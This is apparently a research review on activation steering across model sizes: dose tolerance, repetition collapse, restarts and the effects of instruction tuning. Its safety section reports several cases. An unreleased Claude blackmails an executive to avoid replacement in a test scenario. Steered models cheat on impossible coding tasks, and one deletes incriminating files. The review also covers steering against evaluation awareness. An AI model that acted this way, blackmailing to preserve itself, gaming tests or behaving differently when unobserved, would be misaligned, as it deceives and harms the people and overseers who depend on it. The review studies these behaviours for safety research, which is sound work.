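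Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as error correction, which a model would need if it computes with overlapping features. They acknowledge that the flat response could also be general robustness, or a mechanism that returns activations to the region the model normally uses. The exponent stayed above 2 in all six models, including the smallest, so this selectivity doesn't seem to require a large model.

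One edit may also weaken the model's protection against the next. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found plateaus, regions where small changes have little effect on later layers, around activations the model produced from real text, but not around random points drawn from the same distribution. If a first edit moves an activation away from those that real text produces, a second edit one layer later may meet less resistance. Methods that edit every layer would then be more disruptive than the total size of their edits suggests.

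### Does greater depth drown out a push?

Ali and colleagues suspected that the extra computation in larger Llama 2 models weakens a steering vector. This could happen if each layer shrank the push. If every layer removed 5 percent, 36 percent would be left after 20 layers and 8 percent after 50. If every layer added 5 percent instead, the push would be 2.7 times as long after 20 layers and 11.5 times as long after 50. So we need to know whether layers shrink or enlarge a typical push.

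Two direct measurements suggest that later layers enlarge the push. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), steering turned the last token's activation by about 12 degrees at the steered layer, and the difference grew to more than 40 degrees by the final layer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) steered the sentiment of text from a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Going from one extreme of steering strength to the other changed the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points at layers 5 to 7 and by 59.8 points at layers 9 to 11. The earlier pushes passed through more layers and had more effect, but this may not carry over to ordinary language models.

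However, a disturbance can grow overall while the useful part of it shrinks. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) followed trained steering vectors through a network and found that the shift they caused soon became nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors trained for later layers. An angle of 40 degrees at the last layer therefore doesn't measure how much of the change still serves the intended behaviour. In the worst case, a large disturbance in a deeper model would produce little steering.

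Depth probably sharpens the threshold. A 2025 forum post, *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, varied the number of layers between the edit and the measurement and found that more layers gave sharper plateaus. Depth could explain part of the size trend that Janiak and colleagues found, since OLMo 7B has 32 layers and OLMo 1B has 16, but it can't explain a difference between Qwen2 1.5B and 7B, which both have 28.

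The steering results also give little support to the idea that later layers drown out the push. Qwen2.5 3B has more layers than Qwen2.5 7B, yet it was the one that broke under rotation.

### How disturbed text turns into collapse

A disturbance that survives to the last layer changes the probabilities of the next token. From then on the text itself carries the disturbance forward:

1. The push makes a word linked to the concept more likely, and the model writes it.
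2. In the next pass, the word is part of the input. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so the word and its relatives are now more likely even without the push.
3. The push is still there and raises them again.
4. After a few rounds the recent text consists mostly of the repeated phrase, and little of the original request still affects the next token.

This can happen quickly. In a made-up example, a word starts with a probability of 1 percent, each earlier use triples its odds, and steering multiplies its odds by 3 or by 10.

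| Earlier uses of the word | No steering | Odds × 3 | Odds × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1 | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 8% | 21% | 48% |
| 3 | 21% | 45% | 73% |
| 4 | 45% | 71% | 89% |

The word first appears after about 100 tokens on average without steering, after 34 with the weaker push and after 11 with the stronger one. In a short answer, only the strong push is likely to start a loop. The outcome also depends on how much each use of the word raises the odds of another. If each earlier use multiplied the odds by 1.2 instead of 3, the word's probability under the strong push would be only 17 percent after four uses. The same push could therefore have the same effect on the first token in two models but make only one of them collapse.

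Experiments on unsteered text support the idea that loops depend on how they start. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measured looping by how much of a text a single repeated phrase took up. Replacing two tokens near the start of the repetition cut the rate of looping from 5.9 to 0.7 percent when the model sampled tokens at random, and from 26.6 to 10.8 percent when it always chose the most likely one. The method of choosing tokens therefore also affects apparent tolerance, and studies that use different methods may disagree for that reason alone.

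*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) examined failures in Llama 3.1 8B when it was steered towards and away from seven behaviours with difference-of-means vectors. It sorted them into repetition collapse and truncation collapse, where the answer stops too soon. Collapse set in abruptly, and how easily it happened depended on the behaviour and the direction of the push, so steering towards a behaviour can have a different limit from steering away from it.

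Truncation can happen without a loop, because an answer ends as soon as the model produces a special end token. If that token has a 0.5 percent chance at every step, answers average 200 tokens. A push that raises the chance to 5 percent cuts the average to 20. This may be why stronger steering mostly shortened the answers of OLMo 2 7B in tests by Deshpande and colleagues.

Steering only the first tokens of an answer reduced collapse in Llama 3.1 8B while keeping the intended effect. The feedback loop may explain this, since the opening words would establish the behaviour and later words would follow from them, without continued steering to reinforce repetition. It is not known whether this method helps small models more than large ones.

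Besides repetition and early stopping, generation can fail in ways that a detector for repeated phrases alone would miss. In its tests on fiction, *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* found that the story drifted under every method of generation, while constant steering raised incoherence the most. Steered models also lapsed into the voice of a chat assistant, which unsteered models rarely did.

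Larger models can also fall into loops. *Steering the Language Axis* measured repetition in models steered from English to Chinese. Strong steering in the later layers made Qwen 3.5 2B repeat itself even when it had switched languages. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.1 8B also repeated themselves under strong steering, although Granite was fairly stable under weaker steering.

### Restarting in the middle of an answer

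The same feedback can help a model recover while the push continues, if off-topic words in the text make a correction likely. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in five chat models. They asked each model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and boosted an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token. A judge model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

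In one case, the boosted feature was about body positions. Llama 3.3 70B began its explanation of probability by talking about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

| Model | Layers left after the push | Answers with a restart | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 1.2% or less | Under 1% |
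| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 1.2% or less | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 1.2% or less | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24 | 1.2% or less | Under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 7.4% | 3.8% |

Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The researchers chose a strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30, so the large model wasn't simply receiving a milder push. But they steered it at a shallower relative depth than the others, 41 percent of the way through instead of 48 to 62 percent, and the 47 layers that remained may have helped it recover.

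The restarts seem to depend on specific features. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that responded differently when answers matched their questions than when the answers were shuffled. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, a 25 percent reduction. Zeroing random features with similar activity had no such effect. About half of the 26 were more active on matching answers and half on mismatched ones, so the group is not a simple off-topic detector.

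Seeing off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the opening of a derailed answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, against 2 to 3 percent for the steered model in the same comparison. About 95 percent of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering.

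It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues compared three ways of continuing an answer under steering and scored the continuations for relevance. With no on-topic text to start from, the average was 8.7. After an ordinary on-topic passage of matching length it was 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Recent on-topic words account for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the wording of the correction is unusually helpful context, or because the restart activates other internal mechanisms.

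Recovery also occurs only within a narrow range of intervention strengths. Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the one that lowered first-attempt scores to 30. At higher strengths, the text became repetitive and recovery was rarer. The study used a repetition penalty, which discourages the model from reusing words, so its results don't measure how soon each model would collapse without one.

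Explicit restarts are too rare to account for the size effect. More than 96 percent of the large model's steered answers didn't recover this way, while the coherence gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B in *Mind the Performance Gap* is an average over all answers. Recovery without an explicit restart could matter more, but the judge didn't count it. The researchers tried a separate judge for gradual recovery, but didn't use it for their figures because its top cases averaged 8.2 by its own scores and 3.3 by human scores.

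We also can't attribute the difference to size. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that testing five models from two families doesn't separate the effects of size, architecture and training, and Gemma 2 27B recovered no more often than the small models. Training can change the behaviour. After fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, Llama 3.1 8B restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. An instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the restart rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, but had less effect on smaller models.

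### Instruction tuning can look like size

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to answer requests. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (June 2026), Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues compared the tuned and base versions of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). They used three steering methods to insert 60 concepts, such as carrots, into answers to general prompts like "Tell a story".

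Steering made base models express the concept, but they lost fluency, often by repeating sentences such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." In the tuned models, steering hardly raised the concept score above its normal level, and the answers stayed fluent and relevant to the prompt. Steering to reduce toxic language still had some effect on the tuned models.

If a tuned model barely responds to the push, its score doesn't show whether it tolerates more than its base version. The paper gives one score for each method and model, not a full dose curve, so a tuned model might respond to a stronger push and then collapse like its base version. The push toward carrots also conflicts with the prompt, which never asks for them, and tuning trains a model to follow prompts. Tuned models can be steered in other settings. Vu and Nguyen, for example, changed refusals in six chat models.

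Jeong's emotion experiments bear more directly on tolerance. In all four pairs of base and tuned models, both versions fell into the same regime, so tuning didn't keep Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 1.5B from breaking. The evidence is limited, but it is stronger for instruction tuning lowering steerability than for it raising tolerance.

Differences in post-training may explain a good deal of the apparent effect of size on steerability. Any comparison of a base model with a chat model is therefore unreliable as evidence about size, and so is a comparison of chat models from different releases. *Mind the Performance Gap* and McKenzie and colleagues both compare Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B, so they aren't independent evidence about size. A change in Meta's post-training between the two releases could have affected both studies in the same way.

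Post-training can't explain the whole difference between sizes, because Macocco and colleagues also found that steering became less effective as models grew, and they describe this pattern mainly in base models. But Wu and colleagues found no clear trend with size in Qwen3 base models once they used relative doses. A study could separate the effects of size and post-training by steering both the base and tuned versions of every model in a range of sizes, with matched doses. If the gap between sizes were much larger among the tuned models, post-training would account for the extra gap.

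### How recovery could reconcile opposite results

Recovery would raise tolerance and lower steerability together. Suppose a small and a large model are identical except that the large one cancels half of every push. The small model reaches half the maximum effect at a dose of 0.1 and collapses at 0.3, so for the large model those doses are 0.2 and 0.6. With the response curve used earlier for potency, the results would be:

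| Dose | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 69% of the full effect | 36% of the full effect |
| 0.4 | Collapsed | 80% of the full effect, still coherent |

An experimenter who used only the lower dose would report that large models are harder to steer, as Ali and colleagues did, while one who used the higher dose would report that small models break, as Vu and Nguyen did. Tuning the dose for each model would show that small and large models can be steered equally well.

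Some results don't fit a uniform recovery, which would reduce the intended effect and the damage equally and leave the ratio of tolerance to half-effect dose unchanged. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, the large model lost much less coherence for a similar gain in style, so it would have to repair the damage more than it cancels the style. In the Gemma 3 test, the usable range narrowed with size, so the large models would have to resist the false answer more than the damage. Selective recovery could produce both patterns, since later layers cancel some directions and strengthen others. Because it could explain either outcome, it needs a separate test.

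Researchers could separate the two stages by steering each model while it processes fixed human text. The model then never receives its own mistakes as input, so any extra prediction error arises within the forward pass. If a 3-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model showed the same rise in error on fixed text but only the smaller one collapsed when writing freely, the collapse would come from the model processing its own output. If the smaller model already did worse on fixed text, the researchers could repeat the test with the outputs of all later layers held at their unsteered values. If the gap then disappeared, it would come from how the later layers respond to the push.

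## Safety interventions tried on large and frontier models

Anthropic has steered its Claude models in several safety tests. The clearest tolerance figure is for Claude Opus 4.5, where the steering vector could be about a quarter as long as the model's average activation before strange output became noticeable. In a test by an academic researcher, Llama 3.3 70B stayed fluent with a steering vector about as long as the activation itself. Steering changed behaviour in both models, but the two tests used different directions and different standards of damage, so they don't show which model tolerates steering better.

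### Emotion directions in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for directions linked to 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, ran the stories back through it, and recorded the activations typical of each emotion. The directions respond to more than emotional words. As the amount of painkiller a user claimed to have taken increased, activity rose along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction.

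The researchers then steered an early, unreleased version of the model in a fictional office scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Steering it towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering it towards "calm" cut the rate to zero, according to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, which looked for similar directions in small models.

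The text of Anthropic's announcement doesn't report the steering strength for these results or how many answers were incoherent, so they can't be compared directly with other experiments. It describes side effects that a coherence check would miss. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the executive's affair, which destroyed its leverage. The blackmail rate can therefore fall under strong steering while the text still makes sense, so a lower rate doesn't prove that the model has become incoherent.

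Anthropic saw a similar effect in programming tasks with impossible requirements. Subtracting the "calm" vector increased cheating and produced outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and showed no sign of the intervention.

Researchers disagree about what the directions represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that a vector built from stories about desperate characters may capture the situations in the stories rather than the emotion. Steering could then work by making the model respond as if it were in such a situation. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that details of the story settings may partly confound their vectors.

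Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. The forum post *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that weakly steering one model towards calm at layer 16 lowered its blackmail rate from 67 to 13 percent, while steering it towards desperate raised the rate to 80 percent. At twice the strength, steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left most answers coherent, but random directions of the same strength made the output unusable. This reverses the more common finding that random vectors do less harm than real ones.

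In the same post, removing a direction that predicted blackmail brought the blackmail rate to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish. Steering can also have opposite effects in different models. *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat* reports that steering Gemma 2 2B towards a mix of calm and confident raised cheating from 26 to 44 percent.

### Reducing awareness of being tested

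A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. Steering against this awareness is one way to estimate how the model would behave without it.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to behave differently during evaluations, then added a steering vector that made it act as it did in deployment. The researchers could tell that steering had worked because they already knew how the model behaved in deployment. Nobody knows this in advance for a frontier model, so it is harder to tell whether steering has revealed the model's ordinary behaviour or disturbed it.

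Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model, describes tests of 14 directions related to evaluation awareness, ten of them sparse-autoencoder features and four derived from contrasting prompts. The researchers subtracted each direction at every token while the model responded to 100 artificial scenarios in which it could misbehave.

Without steering, the model remarked on being tested in over 80 percent of the scenarios and never took a misaligned action. Steering with each direction made these remarks significantly less common. With most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 percent, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions at a rate of about 11 percent without steering.

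Steering with ten random features, scaled to the same length as the other features, produced no misaligned actions in roughly a thousand answers. This is good evidence that an arbitrary disturbance of this size doesn't cause misbehaviour. The control is less informative about the four prompt-based vectors, because Anthropic multiplied them by a common coefficient without equalising their lengths.

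The published rates are weak evidence of how strong an intervention the models can tolerate, because Anthropic tuned the strength by trial and error to get large effects without serious degradation and used a classifier to exclude garbled transcripts. It set the features to a fixed multiple of the average activation length but did not report the multiple.

Subtler damage could also be mistaken for misalignment. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing the reasoning that usually accompanies such an action. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning. In either case, the result would not show how an undamaged model behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

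In automated audits, where another model questions Claude over many turns, Anthropic had to use weaker interventions than in shorter interactions to avoid degrading Claude's output. The damage probably builds up as each reply feeds into the next.

Training also changed how the model responded to steering. In an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, steering with almost all the directions eliminated remarks about testing, and steering increased misaligned actions more than it did in the final version. Both snapshots come from the same model's training, so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

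### A stated dose for Claude Opus 4.5

In the tests described in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic subtracted vectors at the middle layer with a length of 0.25 times the average activation length there. Anthropic found that this was roughly the greatest strength that kept degenerate or otherwise strange output negligible. Subtracting a vector of that size at right angles to an activation of average length turns the activation by 14 degrees and leaves 97 percent of its original content after normalisation.

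Steering reduced remarks about testing, but its other effects were small. The table compares them with those of random sparse-autoencoder features.

| Test | Effect of steering against evaluation awareness | Effect of random features |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audits | Modest rise in misaligned behaviour | Similar but weaker |
| Blackmail scenario | Slight rise with some directions | No rise |
| Two other scenarios with a chance to misbehave | No change | Not described separately |
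| Refusing to help deceive a user | Worse with several directions, better with some | Sometimes as large |
| Resisting a user's false beliefs | Worse with several directions, better with some | Sometimes as large |
| Multiple-choice biology questions | No significant change | Not described separately |

Anthropic attributes some of the rise in the audits to the disturbance itself, because random features had a similar effect. The blackmail result looks more specific to evaluation awareness, although the effect was slight. The biology scores suggest that a dose of 0.25 did little damage to the model's knowledge, but multiple-choice questions can't show whether long answers became worse.

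Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness affects Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. The vectors and tests differed between the two models, and the doses may have too, so the comparison is only approximate.

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also tested suppressing these representations in Claude Mythos. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model makes significantly more remarks about testing than earlier models did, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

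### The same approach in open models

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, from August 2026, steered four open models using 16 contrasting prompt pairs from the study that steered a model to act as if deployed. Anthropic took some of its prompts for Opus 4.5 from that study too, so the two sets of steering directions should be related. The August paper measured steering strength as a multiple of average activation length.

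The paper's main result concerns steering towards evaluation awareness, because the unsteered models hardly ever mentioned being tested, which left little room for a decrease. A judge model scored such mentions from 0 to 3. The researchers also tried steering strengths up to 1 on a few samples and checked for empty, repetitive or senseless output.

| Model | Largest rise in score | Lowest dose with broken output |
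|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B | About 0.7 | None up to 1 |
| Olmo3 32B | About 0.2 | None up to 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | About 1.5 | None up to 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Irregular | 0.8 |

The only model that broke was the larger one in its family, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if small models were more fragile. But a strength of 0.8 may overstate its tolerance. Qwen3 32B still gave empty answers at many combinations of layer and strength in the main experiment, which used 1,000 prompts and strengths of at most 0.6. The 2,048-token limit could have caused some of these, since a model that uses all its tokens on reasoning never reaches its answer.

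In the Olmo family, the smaller model responded more strongly to the same relative dose. The researchers scored layers across the whole 7-billion-parameter model but only layers 22 to 40 of the 32-billion-parameter model, so they may have missed a more responsive layer in the larger model. The doses are also approximate because the average activation length included padding, the filler that makes prompts in a batch equally long.

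*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness affected safety behaviour differently across open models.

### A push as long as the activation

Among studies that describe the resulting text, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used the largest dose. Most of the paper compares how six frontier models respond to pressure in their prompts, which it also calls steering. The study edited activations in only one of the six, Llama 3.3 70B.

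The target behaviour was a mild one, asking a clarifying question instead of answering when a request conflicted slightly with common values, such as a request for an unkind message. Llama did this in 42 of 100 cases. Jalal-Kamali used half the prompts to build a difference-of-means vector between the two kinds of response, and tested it on the other half by adding it at every token at layer 40 of 80, where the median activation length was 12.1.

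| Push | Dose | Answers that asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | −0.99 | 0% |
| −6 | −0.50 | 4% |
| −3 | −0.25 | 16% |
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| +3 | 0.25 | 50% |
| +6 | 0.50 | 60% |
| +12 | 0.99 | 86% |

The paper's headline change, from 0 to 86 percent, compares the strongest steering in each direction. The unsteered model's rate was 40 percent, so steering raised it by 46 points at one extreme and lowered it by 40 at the other. Jalal-Kamali reports that the text stayed fluent and on task at both extremes. At the positive extreme, the model asked several clarifying questions at once.

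This result is striking because a push at right angles with a dose of 1 replaces nearly a third of the original content. When Wu and colleagues pushed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards Paris, it repeated itself at a dose of only 0.35. But the 70-billion-parameter model already asked for clarification in two-fifths of cases, and the text can continue normally after that choice. A push towards Paris raises the probability of a few particular words at every token, which makes repetition more likely.

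The evidence of fluency is also limited. Jalal-Kamali reports no coherence scores and tested one behaviour on 50 prompts. When McKenzie and colleagues boosted unrelated features in the same model, it went off topic, although it sometimes corrected itself.

Removing the direction at all 80 layers gave similar results. The number of answers with clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction barely changed the rate, though it altered the wording of most answers. Jalal-Kamali didn't report adding random vectors at a dose of 1, so we don't know whether the model would tolerate any vector of that length or only this one.

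### Comparing the doses

The next table puts the results on one scale as far as the sources allow.

| Model and target | Dose | Effect | State of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, early version, emotions | Not given in the announcement | Blackmail rose from 22% to 72%, or fell to 0 | No coherence figures |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluation awareness | Multiple not given | Misaligned actions rose from 0 to at most 8–9% | Garbled transcripts excluded |
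| Claude Opus 4.5, evaluation awareness | 0.25 | Small or no change in misaligned behaviour | Strange output negligible |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asking for clarification | About 1 | Rate rose from 40% to 86%, or fell to 0 | Described as fluent |
| Olmo3 32B, evaluation awareness | Up to 1 | Score rose by about 0.2 of 3 | No breakdown found |
| Qwen3 32B, evaluation awareness | 0.8 | Irregular | Some answers empty |

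Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest tolerance in the table, but this could easily be because the studies used different standards of damage. Anthropic looked for the point at which strange output of any kind stopped being negligible, in tests that included long audits, whereas the August study looked for obvious breakdown in a few samples. The same model could have a tolerance of 0.25 by Anthropic's standard and more than 1 by the August study's.

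The unit may also be misleading. A dose of 0.25 would be 0.79 times as long as the part of Opus 4.5's activations that varies between texts if the average cosine between those activations were 0.9, but only 0.28 times as long if it were 0.2. The card doesn't report the average cosine, so an outsider can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Claude's size is also uncertain. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* describes it as having hundreds of billions of parameters but gives no source. The largest open model with a relative dose is Qwen2.5 72B, which Wu and colleagues tested on word probabilities without checking the text it would write. Llama 3.1 405B has open weights, so it would allow a test at a known, much larger size.

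### Steering in a released product

Anthropic also planned to use steering in deployment. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 announced measures to make Claude less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would modify some requests and steer the model without telling the user.

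After strong criticism, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours. Mowshowitz reports that requests triggering the safeguard now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version of the document described the initial safeguards.

Researchers usually steer a model to change one behaviour while keeping the quality of its answers, but this safeguard was meant to make certain answers less useful. A low tolerance for steering would matter less for those answers, but it would still matter if the safeguard affected unrelated requests by mistake. A user who received a poor answer could not have known whether steering had caused it.

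### Who can run and check these tests

Activation interventions require the model's weights or access to its internal computations. Developers have both for their own models, and anyone with enough hardware can edit an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model normally see only its output. In Jalal-Kamali's comparison, the need for weights ruled out four of the six models.

Outside institutions sometimes get early access to models, but not necessarily to their activations. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 for eight days and found no sabotage of safety research. Its published summary describes only behavioural tests. The institute found that the model mentioned being tested in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning, compared with 26.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that the final version did so somewhat more often than the tested version.

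Outsiders can compare these behavioural results with how the released models behave, allowing for changes made before release. They can't recompute Anthropic's steering vectors, measure its doses or inspect the transcripts it excluded. They also can't reproduce the unsteered rate in the blackmail experiment, because Anthropic never released the version of Sonnet 4.5 it tested, and the released version rarely blackmails.

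The open-model studies are much easier to check because the model weights are available, as is the code for both Jalal-Kamali's study and the August study. Jalal-Kamali also compared 50 unsteered answers from a local copy of Llama with those from the commercial service used in the main experiment, and 48 received the same label.

A developer could make its results more useful without releasing weights by publishing the dose relative to activation length, the share of broken answers at each dose, and the same figures for random vectors. Anthropic calls for more systematic ways to measure degradation and tune steering strength. If it published these figures for several sizes of Claude, outsiders could at least see whether tolerance to steering rises with size within one family of frontier models.

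## When a small-model result carries over to a frontier system

Outside researchers can freely test activation interventions only on open models, and most of these are far smaller than the systems whose safety is in question. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether methods developed on smaller models transfer to frontier ones.

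Researchers make four inferences from small models to larger ones: an intervention that failed will fail again, one that worked will work again, its side effects will recur, and a direction that caused a behaviour will still cause it. There is fairly good evidence that an intervention that works in one model will work at some strength in larger models of the same family. The required strength, the amount of damage and the explanation for the effect are much less likely to carry over.

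### One direction in four sizes of Qwen3

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reports the widest test within a model family. Vitenko built a steering direction in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and used it in models with up to 235 billion. The aim was to shorten reasoning by making the models less often write something like "Wait" and recheck their work.

Vitenko trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At 35 points in one solution, the model was about to recheck its work and the description predicted doubt. Vitenko edited each of these descriptions to predict that the model would continue the solution instead. Averaging the differences between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions gave a direction. To transfer this direction to a larger model, Vitenko ran the same text through both models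 and fitted a linear map between their activations.

The table gives the dose added at each paragraph break and the results on 400 standard maths questions and on 128 harder competition problems.

| Model | Dose | Output saved, standard | Accuracy change, standard | Unsteered accuracy, competition | Accuracy change, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.0 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | 50.0% | −7.0 points |
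| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 points | 72.7% | −3.2 points |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 points | 76.6% | −5.4 points |
| 235B | 1.5 | 35.1% | −0.8 points | 83.4% | −5.6 points |

The savings are similar partly by design. For each larger model, Vitenko chose the strength whose saving on separate development questions came closest to the small model's, provided accuracy stayed within a limit. The doses are more informative because they show how strong an intervention each model needed for a similar effect, and they don't rise or fall steadily with size. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the mapping alone doesn't explain the savings.

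### If an intervention failed on a small model

A small model's failure is weak evidence about larger models unless we know why it happened. If the small model collapsed before its behaviour changed, a larger one may still have a range of intervention strengths that changes behaviour without causing collapse. Crowded features, a weak concept direction or poor recovery could each cause such a collapse, and each might be less severe in a larger model. For example, Vu and Nguyen's basic rotation left the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 coherent, but an experimenter who tried it only on the 3-billion-parameter version would have rejected it.

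If the small model stayed coherent but didn't respond, the dose may have been too low. A larger model with better recovery would respond even less at that dose, so the failure would carry over there but might not at a higher dose. The failure may also come from poor settings, as it often did when Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors with the defaults.

Anisotropy could make the prediction wrong in either direction, because it depends more on the model family than on size.

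### If it worked

An intervention's success on a small model is better evidence about a larger one than its failure is, at least within a model family. Vitenko's results support this, as does *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), which steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, using a linear map fitted between the models' output tables. In most cases, the transferred vectors showed similar trends to the 8B model's own vectors.

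The main danger is using the small model's dose on the larger one. Vitenko's largest model received twice the dose of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model's dose might have had too little effect on it. Raising the dose further was also risky, since at a dose of 2 the largest model reached its length limit in 39 percent of answers. Someone with access only to the small model could not have known either fact.

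Recovery and heavier post-training can weaken a frontier model's response to an intervention, so a small-model result would overestimate how well the intervention works there. The small-model result would underestimate the effect if crowding and weak directions become less of a problem as models grow.

Success in one model family is less reliable evidence that a method will work in another. DoLa is an example, although it adjusts output probabilities instead of activations. Its original study reported results only for Llama 1 models. When Da Silva and colleagues repeated the test with corrected scoring, DoLa raised one measure of truthfulness from 0.41 to 0.52 in Llama 1 7B but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen2 72B.

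The harm from overestimating an intervention depends on its purpose. If a developer uses steering as a safeguard, the unwanted behaviour may continue. If an evaluator uses it to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, a model that counteracts the steering will keep behaving as it does in tests, and the evaluator may mistake the failed intervention for evidence of good behaviour.

### If it had side effects

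Some side effects of an intervention are part of the intended change. Others come from disturbing unrelated computations, and crowded features, weak directions and poor recovery all produce these. If those problems ease with size, a large model will suffer less damage than small-model results suggest. Crowding of features, or superposition, might not ease, however, because a larger model may also represent more features.

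There is less reason to expect a side effect to shrink in larger models when it is part of the intended change. Vitenko's direction suppresses useful checks as well as needless ones. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy did not change on the easiest level of another set of maths problems but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. The losses on competition problems persisted in models of up to 235 billion parameters. Only the 8-billion-parameter model clearly lost less than the smallest one, by 3.8 points (interval 0.4 to 7.1). Losing useful checks is a plausible cause, although Vitenko notes that the tests don't separate it from other effects of steering.

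The standard questions would have been misleading. The three larger models answered at least 97.8 percent of them correctly without steering, and steering lowered their accuracy by less than one point. A benchmark has to be difficult for the larger model too if it is to show whether damage carries over.

It is riskier to assume that a large model will have no side effects because a small one had none. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that researchers can't study an emergent behaviour in models below the size at which it appears. In Anthropic's tests, strong steering towards anger led Claude to throw away its means of blackmail. Researchers could not have found this side effect in a model too weak to attempt blackmail.

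### If a direction caused a behaviour

Even when steering works in both a small model and a frontier system, it can be wrong to infer that it works by the same mechanism. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors for the intended task with other vectors of the same length. In its Llama model, the intended direction clearly mattered, with an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, compared with −0.32 to 0.09 for the four comparison vectors. In its Qwen model, three other structured vectors worked at least as well as the intended one, scoring between 0.61 and 0.67 compared with 0.54, although a random vector scored only 0.18.

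The paper also changed which output labels stood for which answers while keeping the task the same. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse when the labels changed. The vector may therefore favour certain output words instead of making the model perform the task. If so, a larger model could write the same words under steering without sharing the proposed mechanism.

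Weak directions and crowded features make this kind of error more likely. A vector can change behaviour through unrelated features that it contains or overlaps with, and those features may be arranged differently in the larger model. The result is too much confidence in the explanation. Strong interventions add to the problem. Vitenko had to keep the dose at 0.25 when testing single edits, because at higher doses even the control edits suppressed doubt.

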